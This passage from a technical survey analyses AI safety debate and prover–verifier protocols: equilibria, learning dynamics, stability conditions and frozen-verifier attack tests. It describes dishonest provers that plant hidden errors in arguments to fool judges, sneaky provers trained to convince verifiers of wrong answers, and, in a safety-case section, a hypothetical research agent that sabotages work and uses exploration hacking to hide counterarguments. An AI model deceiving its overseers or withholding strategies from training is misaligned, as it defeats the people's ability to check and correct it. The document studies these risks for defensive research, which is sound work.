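Two of the theorems follow from these signs. In Theorem 4, the prover treats the verifier as fixed. While a is below 1, the gradient in b is positive, so b falls. Some blanks then come from input 0, which makes a blank less convincing than token 1, so a rises until it reaches 1. In Theorem 5, the prover anticipates the verifier's response. Its gradients in a and b are both positive whenever a and b are below 1, because x − ln(1 + x) is positive for every x > 0 and −ln(1 − y) − y is positive for every y between 0 and 1. Both probabilities therefore fall to zero, and the prover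 sends only blanks. Only the gradient in a changes sign between the two cases, although Anil and colleagues describe the second as exactly the opposite of the first.

The reversal comes from the verifier's adaptation. Suppose the prover raises a from 0.5 to 0.6. If the verifier does not react, the prover's loss falls by 0.065. But fewer of the blanks now come from input 1, so an adapted verifier accepts them 45% of the time instead of 50%. This raises the prover's loss on every blank it still sends, on either input, and its overall loss is 0.031 higher than at a = 0.5.

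More generally, an adapted verifier satisfies

aq₁ + bq₀ + (2 − a − b)q₂ = 1,

so it accepts half of all messages on average, whatever the prover does. An anticipating prover cannot raise this average and can only change how acceptance is distributed across messages. Since −ln q is convex, the prover's loss is lowest when the verifier accepts everything at the same rate, which happens when the messages carry no information. Sending only blanks gives a loss of 2 ln 2, or 1.39, while always proving a "yes" gives 3.14. If the prover's loss were simply the probability of rejection, which is linear in q, an anticipating prover would be indifferent. The failure therefore depends on the logarithm in the loss as well as on anticipation.

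The good outcome depends on the prover ignoring how the verifier will react. This leaves the prover worse off but gives the verifier a reliable protocol. A training method that rewarded the prover for its effect on the verifier's later updates could remove the verifier's advantage, even if every individual reward stayed the same.

### A line of equilibria that attracts as a whole

At a = 1, all blanks come from input 0, so an adapted verifier accepts a blank exactly as rarely as it accepts token 0. The prover is then indifferent between the two on input 0, and the gradient in b is zero. The points with a = 1 and b < 1 form a line of Nash equilibria. At each of them the verifier accepts only token 1, so its decisions are correct up to the smoothing error. These equilibria are honest in the sense that the accepted answers are correct, although the prover still argues for "yes" on every input.

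The point on the line where play ends depends on where it starts. If the verifier is always fully adapted and the prover follows its gradients in a and b directly, play from a = b = 0.5 ends at a = 1 and b = 0, while play from a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 ends at a = 1 and b of about 0.45. If a drops from 1 to 0.99 at b = 0.5, it returns to 1, but b ends up slightly lower, by less than 0.001. If only b changes, play does not return to the original point.

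Therefore, no single point on the line is attracting, but the line as a set is. Play that starts close enough to the line stays close and converges to some point on it. Stability of the set is enough here because the verifier makes the same decisions at every point on the line.

The line of equilibria in the checking game was less safe, because drift along it could reduce the prover's margin until the prover did better by lying. On the channel, the margin for sending the proof on input 1 is ln((1 + λ)/λ), which is about 3.04 at λ = 0.05 and does not change as b drifts. The only point that needs care is the end of the line at b = 1, where the prover sends no blanks and the verifier is therefore not trained to reject them. If the verifier comes to accept blanks more often than token 0, the prover starts to send them on input 0, and the verifier then learns to reject them again.

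### What the verifier's speed contributes

According to Theorem 4, gradient descent converges with "reasonable learning rates", but the proof also assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover, so that the formulas for an adapted verifier hold throughout.

Near the line, this assumption is unnecessary. The margin of 3.04 keeps a at 1, so only b and the verifier's acceptance rates can vary. When a = 1, the best values of q₀ and q₂ are both λ/(1 + 2λ) whatever b is, so a small change in b has no effect on the verifier's gradients. The game Jacobian for these variables is therefore triangular. Its eigenvalue for b is zero, and its eigenvalues for the acceptance rates are the verifier's own curvatures, which are positive as long as the prover sometimes sends each token. Changing the learning-rate ratio rescales these eigenvalues but cannot change their signs.

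The players' relative learning speeds affect whether play gets near the line at all. Suppose the verifier starts with q₀ = q₁ = 0.3 and q₂ = 0.5, and the prover learns much faster than the verifier. The blank is the most convincing message on both inputs, so a and b fall to zero. The verifier then sees only blanks, half of them from each input, and keeps accepting them half the time. It never sees token 1, so it never learns that token 1 is a proof. Neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone, and small changes in the prover's strategy die out.

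Play on the channel can therefore stay in an uninformative set of equilibria as well as on the honest line. A fast verifier avoids the uninformative set because it learns to trust token 1 while the prover is still sending it. Prover errors also help. Each time the prover sends token 1 by accident, the verifier becomes slightly more likely to accept it, and once q₁ exceeds 0.5, the prover gains by sending it deliberately.

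The paper's training advice is consistent with this analysis. Anil and colleagues found that making several verifier updates per prover update helped, especially in keeping the verifier from ignoring the prover's messages early in training. They also recommend training the prover to solve the problem before the game begins, so that its first messages correlate with the correct answer.

### Who chooses first

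The gradients on the channel illustrate a more general question about the order of play. Anil and colleagues vary when each player chooses its strategy, meaning the weights of its network, and when the players learn which problem they face, which gives eight orders. For each order, they ask whether every complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium, and whether the converse holds.

| Order of choice | Is every good protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a good protocol? | Failure |
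|---|---|---|---|
| Both players together, then the problem | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Verifier, prover, problem | Yes | Yes | None |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Yes | Yes | None |
| Prover, verifier, problem | No | No | Flooding the zone |
| The four orders in which the verifier chooses after seeing the problem | No | No | Trivial verifier |

A trivial verifier chooses its weights after seeing the problem and picks a network that always gives the right answer to that one problem, so it does not need a proof. In the coordination problem, the verifier ignores the prover and the prover sends nothing useful, like the players who exchange only blanks. Neither can start a protocol alone. In flooding the zone, named after a disinformation tactic, the prover moves first and prefers to give the verifier no information (Theorem 5).

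If the verifier chooses first, it will commit to a complete and sound rule. The prover's best reply to such a rule is to send correct proofs, which gives the verifier zero loss, while any other rule leaves the verifier with a positive loss. Every verifier-led equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, but the uninformative equilibria are Nash equilibria that are not verifier-led.

The paper's table also lists gradient descent on the channel as converging locally to verifier-led equilibria, but the proofs cover only simultaneous and prover-led play. The claim is plausible. Suppose the prover always plays its best reply and q₁ starts above q₂. The prover then sends token 1 on input 1, and on input 0 it sends whichever of token 0 and the blank the verifier accepts more often. The verifier learns to raise q₁ and lower the others, so q₁ stays above q₂ and play approaches the honest protocol. If q₁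 instead starts at 0.3 and q₂ at 0.5, play can get stuck at the uninformative equilibrium described above, so this convergence can only be local.

The two ways of reaching the honest outcome require opposite orderings of the learning rates. For verifier-led equilibria, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, recommend updating the prover faster than the verifier and adding a term to the verifier's gradient that accounts for the prover's reaction. Theorem 4 assumes that the verifier learns faster and that neither player anticipates the other's reaction. A developer therefore cannot combine the two results into a single rule about which network should learn faster.

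### Attacking a frozen verifier

Anil and colleagues tested the channel with small neural networks and 16 tokens. The networks took turns updating with Adam, with five verifier updates for each prover update. The verifier soon learned that token 0 meant "no", and by about 400 iterations it had begun to learn the full protocol.

They did not judge success by the verifier's accuracy during training, because that accuracy can be high when the verifier has only learned which messages the prover tends to send and isn't checking a proof. Suppose the prover sends the blank on every input 1 and token 0 on every input 0. The verifier learns to accept blanks, and its more likely answer is always correct. But the prover could also send blanks on input 0, and the verifier would accept about 95% of them.

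The researchers therefore froze the verifier and trained the prover for another 500 steps to get as many "yes" answers as possible. Separately, they dropped the prover and optimised the messages directly. The first attack corresponds to a prover that chooses its strategy before seeing the problem, and the second to one that chooses afterwards. Together they imitate the two verifier-led orders that have no failure mode.

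| Task and training | Recall under both attacks | Precision, retrained prover | Precision, optimised messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel, prover–verifier game | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Channel, cooperative training | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Images, prover–verifier game | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Images, cooperative training | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In cooperative training, the prover argued for the correct answer on every input, so the verifier never saw a misleading message. Recall is the share of true "yes" cases that the verifier accepts, and precision is the share of accepted cases that are truly "yes". With balanced inputs and a recall of 1.0, precision is at least 0.5 even if the verifier accepts everything, so the zeros cannot be precision in this sense. The paper's captions also label the quantity specificity, the share of true "no" cases that the verifier rejects. A value of zero makes sense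 for specificity and means that the attacked cooperative verifier accepted every "no" case.

The frozen-verifier attack tests the prover's half of the equilibrium condition, just as Farnia and Ozdaglar's frozen discriminator tested the generator's half. A verifier that withstands the attack is consistent with an equilibrium. Recall is also needed, because the prover also cannot gain against the frozen verifier at an uninformative equilibrium, where the verifier learns nothing from the prover. A failed attack does not prove that no convincing false proof exists, as Anil and colleagues acknowledge, since the optimiser may not have found one.

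The test also doesn't show that joint training would stay at the honest protocol. On the channel, the researchers stopped training once the frozen verifier reached perfect precision and recall, so the score of 1.0 was a condition for ending the run. The result does show that training can reach the honest protocol, which agrees with Theorem 4.

### Finding a plus in an image

The second task, FindThePlus, uses images of 10 × 10 red and blue pixels. Each image contains one plus sign, three pixels wide, and the prover always argues that the plus is blue. The verifier can examine only parts of the image and relies on the prover's message, a vector of 32 numbers, to choose where to look. It can check the pixels there, so a location serves as a proof.

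Training produced such a protocol. When the image contained a blue plus, the prover sent its location, and the verifier looked there and accepted. Otherwise the prover sent the location of the patch that most resembled a blue plus, and the verifier rejected it.

The near-perfect precision on this task is evidence that a robust verifier exists and that training reaches it, but only weak evidence that training settles there. The verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, so the researchers reported the checkpoint with the best score against optimised messages, from the best of four runs.

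The image task also departs from the assumptions of Theorem 4. Training began with one verifier update per prover update. Whenever the verifier's accuracy stayed above 75% for 20 steps in a row, the researchers gave the prover more updates, up to 15 per round, so by the end the prover could be learning much faster than the verifier. Anil and colleagues found that extra prover steps helped turn a nearly robust protocol into a fully robust one. Near the honest line on the channel, a fast prover does no harm, and in practice it also exposes the verifier to stronger attacks. Early in training, however, a fast prover can stop sending proofs before the verifier has learned to recognise them.

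*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) extended prover–verifier games to high-dimensional images. The prover selects from concepts that another model has extracted from the image, and the verifier classifies the image using only that selection. This method outperformed prover–verifier classifiers that work on pixels.

### From the channel to language models

The guarantee for verifier-led play assumes that a perfect protocol exists. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that requiring zero soundness error severely limits the power of the proof system, and argue that the guarantee fails once the verifier may sometimes be fooled. An equilibrium then need not be a valid proof system, or vice versa, because the verifier minimises its average loss, whereas soundness concerns the worst case. If the correct answer is "yes" for nearly all inputs and no perfect rule is available,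 a verifier can do well on average by accepting almost everything.

They fix this by basing both players' losses on the worst input of each kind and letting the verifier ask questions over several rounds. They prove that the valid proof systems are then exactly the approximate verifier-led equilibria. But gradient training normally minimises an average over examples, so the theorem applies to an objective that is harder to train on.

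*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves a related theorem for a game in which a language model writes solutions to mathematics problems. The prover plays two roles: a helpful one, rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky one, rewarded for convincing but incorrect solutions. If the provers can be any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions, a verifier-led equilibrium is necessary and sufficient for completeness and soundness. Completeness here also requires the helpful prover's answers to be correct. The proof assumes that the verifier makes no errors at equilibrium, which is a strong assumption when the verifier is much smaller than the prover. The researchers also say they have no formal guarantee of finding such an equilibrium efficiently with neural networks.

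Their training resembles verifier-led play more than simultaneous gradient play. In each round they train a verifier, freeze it, and then train the prover against it. Both models restart from their initial weights, and only the collection of earlier solutions carries over. This leaves no continuous path of weights to linearise, so the eigenvalue test does not directly describe the procedure. The verifier's resistance to attack can still settle from round to round.

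Kirchner and colleagues measured that resistance with a version of the frozen-verifier test, training new sneaky provers against the verifier from each round. Attacks on verifiers from later rounds generally needed more training steps to succeed. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, none of the three attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps in any round after the initial one. With a thousandth of the compute, two of the attacks worked until round 4.

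Requiring one model to be both correct and checkable can lower its accuracy. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoid this by first training a solver for correctness, then training a translator to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers. They prove that the verifier-led equilibria of the new game are exactly those in which the translator is faithful to the solver and the verifier is complete and sound. The proof relies on the existence of a verifier that classifies every solution correctly.

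In their experiment on school mathematics, the solver reached 57.0% accuracy, and accuracy after translation was 56.9%, while a prover trained in the style of Kirchner and colleagues reached 22.3%. Part of that gap may instead be because the Kirchner-style prover could not reason before writing its proof. The change also alters what an equilibrium guarantees. A faithful translator repeats the solver's mistakes and a sound verifier rejects them, so wrong answers can remain at equilibrium as long as the verifier does not accept them.

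## Prover–estimator debate and its dominant-strategy successor

Developers also hope to use debate on arguments too long for anyone to check in full. The judge sees only a small part of the argument, and the rules determine who picks that part. The rules have to reward honesty even when the honest debater knows that an argument is false but cannot find the mistake in it.

### Obfuscated arguments

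In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described the obfuscated arguments problem, which they had found while testing debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often support a false answer with many plausible steps and a fatal error that neither debater could locate. The honest debater could then say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument, so the judge cannot tell the two cases apart. The simplest example in *Debate update* is RSA-2048, a number that debaters can prove is composite although nobody knows its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater says that it has no prime factors, and splits this into the claims that there are none below some number X and none above X. At least one claim is false, but if an honest debater could always tell which, they could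 find the factors.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) avoided the problem with protocols in which the honest debater can always win with a polynomial amount of work. However, these protocols require that the debaters be able to write out the whole argument.

### The prover–estimator protocol

The same researchers then looked for a protocol that handles obfuscation without a full written argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two debaters different jobs. The prover answers a yes-or-no question and defends the answer. The estimator only states probabilities. In the corrected version of July 2026, the estimator begins by giving a probability that the answer is yes, and each of the d rounds then goes as follows:

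1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It also divides the claim into q subclaims, and a rule such as a majority vote derives the claim's truth from theirs.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, which may depend on one another.
3. The protocol draws answers to the subclaims from these probabilities and applies the rule. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction that the prover named, the prover gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses that amount.
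4. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim.

After the last round, a human judge decides the remaining claim. The prover gains or loses in the same way, except that the judge's verdict replaces the drawn answers. The game is zero-sum.

The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, up to 1 for the judge's verdict. Before the first round of a d-round debate, the protocol draws a yes or no using the estimator's first probability and gives the prover the smallest reward, 1/ρ^(d+1), if the draw matches the prover's answer. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, the stakes are 1/4,096 for this draw, then 1/1,024, 1/256, 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4 for the rounds, and 1 for the verdict.

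In earlier recursive debates, the opponent had to find the false subclaim, but here the prover has to find an error in the estimator's probabilities. This is hard if the prover does not know where its own argument fails. Suppose it falsely claims that a number has no factors, and divides the possible factors into 100 ranges, one of which contains a factor. The estimator says that exactly one range contains a factor, which is consistent with its low probability for the whole claim. It also says that each range is equally likely to be that one, so it gives "no factor here" a probability of 99% for every range. The prover has to find the factor to do better than picking a range at random and calling 99% too low, which gains it 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses it 0.99 in the other, for an average of zero.

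### Which arguments are stable

The estimator can use the same tactic against an honest prover. If a correct proof has 99 steps and needs all of them, the estimator can claim that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. Its estimate for each step is then off by only about 1%, but it is completely wrong about the conclusion.

An honest prover therefore needs a ρ-stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the estimator's probability for every subclaim is within e of the truth, the conclusion these probabilities imply is wrong with probability at most ρe. This kind of stability is a property of the argument and is unrelated to whether training returns to an equilibrium after a disturbance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the smallest possible ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the theory of Boolean functions. For the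 rules in the table, this quantity is the number of answers that support the conclusion divided by the number that must be wrong to overturn it.

| Rule and true state of the subclaims | Answers that must be wrong to overturn the conclusion | Smallest ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All 99 must hold, and all do | 1 of 99 | 99 |
| Majority of 99, and 50 hold | 1 of 50 | 50 |
| Majority of 99, and 66 hold | 17 of 66 | 3.9 |
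| Majority of 99, and all hold | 50 of 99 | 2.0 |
| All 99 must hold, and exactly one fails | That one | 1 |

The last row shows that a prover's argument against a proof is very stable when the prover can point to a single broken step, while an argument defending the same proof is very unstable.

The July 2026 correction changes the definition of stability, and the rewards and theorems change with it. The earlier definition required ρ to be below 1, so that errors shrink between the subclaims and the conclusion. It considered only estimators whose error on each subclaim stays small whatever the answers to the earlier subclaims are. A majority vote over independent evidence seemed to meet this definition, because independent errors tend to cancel. But an estimator's errors can also occur together. For example, it might assign a 10% chance to all 99 true subclaims being false at once. It is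 then off by 10% on each subclaim and by 10% on the majority, so the errors do not cancel. The corrected definition limits only the overall probability of each subclaim, so it includes such joint errors. Under it, ρ is at least 1 for every argument whose conclusion depends on its subclaims.

The correction also makes the rewards grow more slowly. In the earlier version's main theorem, the stakes rose 160-fold each round for an error parameter of 0.05. They now rise only by ρ.

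It remains unclear how many real arguments are stable enough. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary of the original version, Barnes wrote that the protocol does not solve the examples that had revealed the problem, and that its stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate. Irving agreed that the result should not greatly change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are. The corrected definition admits arguments that need every step, but these have ρ = q, and in that case the protocol has no real advantage over picking subclaims at random. Honest arguments in practice can be close to that case. In the partial argument trees for physics problems that Barnes and Christiano published, the largest disagreement at any endpoint was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least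 99% confident to favour the honest side.

### Why rewards grow by ρ

The growing stakes prevent the estimator from hiding an error by spreading it over later rounds. With ρ = 4 and a single round before the judge, the stakes are 1/16, 1/4 and 1. Suppose the correct answer is yes, but the estimator gives it a probability of only 0.6. This error of 0.4 lowers the prover's initial reward by 0.4/16 = 0.025 on average, and the estimator gains the same amount.

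If the estimator then gives accurate probabilities for the subclaims, they contradict its first estimate, and an honest prover receives 0.4/4 = 0.1. The estimator can avoid the contradiction by also being wrong about the subclaims, but with ρ = 4 it must be off by at least 0.1 on one of them. The prover picks that subclaim, and the estimator loses 0.1 at full stakes when the judge rules on it. Either way, the estimator loses 0.075 overall. Its errors can shrink by a factor of 4 per round, but the stakes grow by the same factor, so waiting doesn't help it.

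If the prover answers every claim correctly and always picks the subclaim with the largest error, an error of size e about the original question lowers the estimator's payoff by at least (ρ − 1)e/ρ^(d+1). The estimator therefore does best by being accurate, and the honest prover then receives 1/ρ^(d+1).

A dishonest prover earns almost nothing on average from the later rounds if the estimator's probabilities are good enough that the prover cannot tell them from the truth. This leaves the prover with only the initial reward, which it receives about as often as its answers are correct.

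### How much the theorem guarantees

These two limits give Theorem 6.2, which concerns prover-led equilibria. Such an equilibrium is α-approximate if the estimator cannot gain more than α by changing its reply to any prover strategy, and the prover cannot gain more than α by changing its strategy, given those replies. If α is below ε/ρ^(d+1), the prover's answer is correct with probability above 1 − 5ε in every such equilibrium.

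The proof compares the payoff of an honest prover with that of a prover that is wrong on a share w of questions. The honest prover can get at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1), where the 2ε allows for rare questions on which it lacks the knowledge or a stable argument. The other prover gets at most (1 − w + ε)/ρ^(d+1) against a good estimator, and at most α more if the estimator is only approximately optimal. If its payoff is within α of the best strategy's, w is at most 3ε + 2αρ^(d+1), which is less than 5ε.

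The table shows what this requires for ρ = 4 and ε = 0.05, when payoffs range roughly from −1 to 1.

| Rounds d | Honest prover's payoff, 1/ρ^(d+1) | Tolerance, ε/ρ^(d+1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.00024 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

With five rounds, the theorem applies only if training brings both players within about 10⁻⁵ of their best payoffs, and it then guarantees only that more than 75% of answers are correct. Guaranteeing 99% requires ε = 0.002, which lowers the tolerance to about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

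The guaranteed incentive to be honest can therefore be small compared with the noise in the gradients. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to produce a useful signal, compared with q^d if an opponent picks subclaims at random. For ρ = 4, q = 99 and five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates instead of 9.5 billion. This estimate applies when the reward is large but rare. If something else, such as inconsistent judging, makes every payoff vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, it takes about 170,000 five-round debates to reduce the standard error to the size of the honest payoff, 1/4,096. With ten rounds, the honest payoff is smaller and it takes about 180 billion debates.

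These figures are guaranteed minimums, and nobody has measured the corresponding gradients. An ordinary estimator may make large errors close to the judge, where the stakes are high, and a prover that exposes them earns far more than the minimum. But the proof's other requirements are stricter than they look. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, an honest prover that lacks a stable argument for one question can lose a payoff of about 1, which cancels its honest payoff from about 4,000 other questions. Similarly, if the prover can foresee a wrong verdict by the judge that the estimator does not expect, steering one debate in 4,096 towards it earns as much on average as answering every question correctly.

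The theorem also needs a large enough estimator. In the proof, the estimator's size relative to the prover grows with the inverse square of the small advantage that the prover may keep, which is set to ε/ρ^(d+1). In the five-round example, this factor alone is about 6.7 billion. A smaller estimator may do well in practice, since the figure comes from an upper bound. The proof constructs the estimator by online gradient descent, but each step compares the estimator's probabilities with the true answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody can run this procedure. The proof therefore shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not that training would find one.

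### Play near the honest equilibrium

Theorem 6.2 covers every approximate prover-led equilibrium but not the local dynamics, so it does not establish that training returns to honest play after a disturbance. The rewards partly show whether it does.

When the prover answers honestly and the estimator's probabilities are all correct, there are no errors to find, so the prover receives 1/ρ^(d+1) however it judges the probabilities and whichever subclaims it picks. Training on this reward therefore doesn't maintain the prover's ability to notice errors. The same was true of the critic in the checking game when checking carried no penalty and the prover never lied.

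Let v be the chance that the prover names the right direction of an error in the estimator's first probability, minus the chance that it names the wrong one. An estimator that misstates this probability by e and is accurate afterwards gains e/ρ^(d+1) from the initial draw and loses ve/ρ^d in the first round. It therefore gains overall when v is below 1/ρ, which is 25% for ρ = 4. The honest equilibrium is therefore not strict. As long as the prover is alert enough in every round, there is a set of honest equilibria that differ only in how alert it is. Drift within this set can lead to a point where the estimator gains by lying. As in the checking game, a developer could prevent the drift by planting known errors, here among the estimator's probabilities.

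Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise developers to update the estimator several times for each prover update, so that the prover learns against a nearly optimal reply. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used five estimator updates per prover update. This amounts to a high ratio of the estimator's learning rate to the prover's, which stabilises a leader–follower equilibrium in smooth zero-sum games if the follower's cost curves strictly upward. That result does not apply here, because the estimator's cost against the honest prover in the proof has kinks but no curvature. The prover also gets no reward for alertness while the estimator makes no errors, however often the estimator is updated.

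### Why the prover can lead here

On the binary erasure channel, a prover that anticipated the verifier's response stopped sending information. This happened because the prover that Anil and colleagues study must argue for "yes" on every input, so its payoff falls whenever the verifier learns that the answer is "no". In prover–estimator debate, the prover chooses which answer to defend and receives the initial reward when a well-informed estimator agrees. A prover that answered at random would agree with such an estimator half the time and so receive half the honest payoff.

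The proof also requires the estimator to choose its strategy after the prover. An honest prover gets its guaranteed payoff against any estimator, so it can commit to its strategy in advance. The estimator that limits a dishonest prover is built by running that particular prover many times, so the prover's strategy has to be fixed first.

### A critic that samples subclaims

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen, October 2026) replaces the estimator with a critic that needs no probabilities. The prover again divides its claim into subclaims, but it also states an answer to each, and these answers must imply the claim under the agreed rule. The critic may object that the argument is too sensitive, and if the argument's fractional block sensitivity exceeds the limit ρ, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise the debate continues with one subclaim, which the critic picks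 at random. After d levels, the judge checks the remaining claim, and the prover wins if its answer is correct.

The critic's sampling rule comes from the same calculation as the sensitivity. The calculation gives each subclaim a nonnegative weight, and a set of subclaims must have a total weight of at least 1 if reversing their answers would overturn the conclusion. It uses the weights with the smallest overall total, which equals the fractional block sensitivity. The critic then picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight.

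For example, suppose a prover claims that a finding is reliable because the data are genuine and at least two of three replications succeeded. Its subclaims are that the data are genuine and that each of the three replications succeeded. Fake data would overturn the conclusion, and so would any two failed replications. The best weights are 1 for the data and ½ for each replication, a total of 2.5. The critic therefore checks the data 40% of the time and each replication 20% of the time. This gives it a 40% chance of picking a false subclaim if the data are fake, and the same chance if two replications failed.

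This works for any rule. If the prover's conclusion is false, reversing all its false answers would overturn the conclusion, so these answers have a total weight of at least 1. The total weight of all subclaims is at most ρ, so the critic picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. The same holds at each level, so over d levels the critic leads the judge to a false claim with probability at least ρ^(−d). The critic only needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which of them is false.

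For ρ = 4 and five levels, one run catches a lie with probability at least 1 in 1,024, and about 4,700 runs are enough to catch it with probability 99%. An honest prover never loses if it can answer every subclaim and has an argument within the sensitivity limit at every level. The guarantee applies to each question separately, whereas the prover–estimator guarantee against a dishonest prover is an average over questions. This matters for training because, as in the one-claim debate, a positive average margin is not enough to keep a debater honest.

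*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol can do much better if verdicts are its only source of information about human judgement. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the final claims are all different, a checker that is right with 99% probability needs at least 0.98ρ^d verdicts, or about 1,000 in the example. This holds even if the checker is given the whole argument and an honest critic's help. Long arguments that need every step therefore remain infeasible to check, as they were with the prover–estimator protocol. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checkable proofs and keeping debate for claims supported by less exact evidence.

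### What dominance changes in training

A dominant strategy is best for a player whatever the other player does. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* argues that honesty is dominant for both debaters in the new protocol, and that dominant-strategy equilibria are much more stable and tractable to train in practice than leader–follower equilibria. It reports no training experiment, so the claim about stability and training rests on theory and general experience.

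Part of the statement is well founded. In prover–estimator debate, the estimator that defeats a dishonest prover depends on that prover's strategy, so the estimator has to adapt whenever the prover's strategy changes. In the new protocol, an honest prover wins against every critic, so no other strategy can do better. The critic's behaviour can change how much the prover loses by lying, but it can never give lying a higher payoff than honesty. This removes the mechanism behind the cycles in the costly checking game. Lying could never beat honesty in the one-claim debate either, and there honesty's advantage was also constant.

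Dominance is weaker for the critic. If the prover in the replication example always lies about the data, a critic that always checks the data catches every lie, while the sampling rule catches 40%. In a single run, the rule therefore guarantees a minimum against every prover but is not always the best reply. It becomes nearly optimal against every prover only after enough repeated runs that the critic is almost certain to catch any lie. If developers train both players on single runs, the critic will tend to look where the prover has recently lied, and the prover will tend to move its lies elsewhere.

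Ties in reward also remain. The critic loses to an honest prover whatever it does, so its reward no longer favours the sampling rule, and its choices can drift. If it stops picking some subclaims, a prover can lie about them and win as often as an honest one. Dominance still ensures that lying earns no more reward than honesty, but when the two are tied, any small extra reward for a false answer can determine what the prover learns.

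Even a critic that follows the rule exactly may provide only a small margin. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a lie caught once in 1,024 runs lowers the prover's average payoff by about 0.002 per debate. By the formulas for the one-claim debate, moving from 50% to 99% honesty at this margin takes about 2,350 units of time under the replicator equation and 55,400 under plain policy gradient with a single logit. Both times are about 100 times as long as at a margin of 0.2. If the prover lies in all 256 debates of a batch, there is a 78% chance that the critic catches none of the lies, and the rewards in that batch then contain no evidence against lying.

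This small margin also disappears if honest arguments lose one more debate in 1,024 than dishonest ones for some other reason, such as mistakes on difficult subclaims. The theorem excludes such mistakes by assuming that an honest prover can answer every subclaim correctly. Developers can enlarge the margin by running many debates about the same answer and counting the answer as a loss if the critic catches a lie in any of them. With 1,024 runs, the chance of catching a lie rises to at least 63%, but every answer then needs 1,024 verdicts, and an honest prover has more chances to make a mistake.

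The sampling rule offers a simpler way to avoid drift. If the rule that links subclaims to the conclusion is explicit, as with a majority vote, ordinary software can calculate the weights and pick the subclaims, so the critic has no parameters to train. The prover then trains in a fixed environment where lying about the original question always lowers its expected reward, with no second learner to make play cycle or drift away from honesty. In arguments written in ordinary language, a model may still have to judge how strongly the conclusion depends on each subclaim, and training that model would make the critic a learner again.

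## Training language models in prover–estimator debate

The theorem on prover–estimator debate doesn't show that training reaches an honest equilibrium or stays there. A developer needs evidence of both before relying on a debate-trained system.

### What a safety argument asks of training

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what that evidence would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

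1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much from any other policy.
2. At every such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate does not drift past a somewhat higher limit during deployment.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

Buhl and colleagues expect debaters to approach equilibrium, given enough time, because training rewards good play. Such rewards are not enough to ensure this, since each player in the runaway game also follows its own reward, yet play leaves the equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues also find some theoretical support in the fact that algorithms can efficiently compute equilibria of leader–follower games small enough to write out as a table. But they acknowledge that debate is not such a game, and that gradient descent might take too long or get stuck.

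Their main worry is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn high reward so that training cannot reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it wants to hide from people. They think this is the main obstacle, but say that view is mostly a hunch. The safety case would need evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards, and Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to provide it reliably.

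The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) likewise asks, in its *Research Agenda* (2025), for a reason to believe that training has reached an equilibrium when it converges. The team notes that standard learning theory guarantees near-optimal results only for convex problems, and training neural networks is not a convex problem.

### Where local stability would help

Buhl and colleagues split claim 1 into three parts: an equilibrium between models of realistic size exists, training has converged to a local equilibrium, and that local equilibrium is approximately global. Local stability bears on the second part. Their proposed evidence for it is diminishing returns from further training and outputs that look roughly reasonable. The GANs that collapsed once researchers froze the discriminator show that this evidence is not enough. Training can also slow down near a saddle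 or at a non-Nash attractor. Eigenvalue estimates and training against a frozen opponent would help to distinguish these cases from a local equilibrium.

Local stability also bears on claim 3. Buhl and colleagues propose to keep training during deployment, with debates about the agent's answers and actions and regular updates under the same reward. If the honest equilibrium is attracting, these updates correct small disturbances, but the speed of correction also matters. Suppose that changes in the questions add 0.1 percentage points to the error rate between updates, and each update removes 5% of the excess over the equilibrium level. The excess then settles at 2 percentage points. If each update removes only 0.5%, the excess rises toward 20 points, even though the equilibrium is attracting in both cases.

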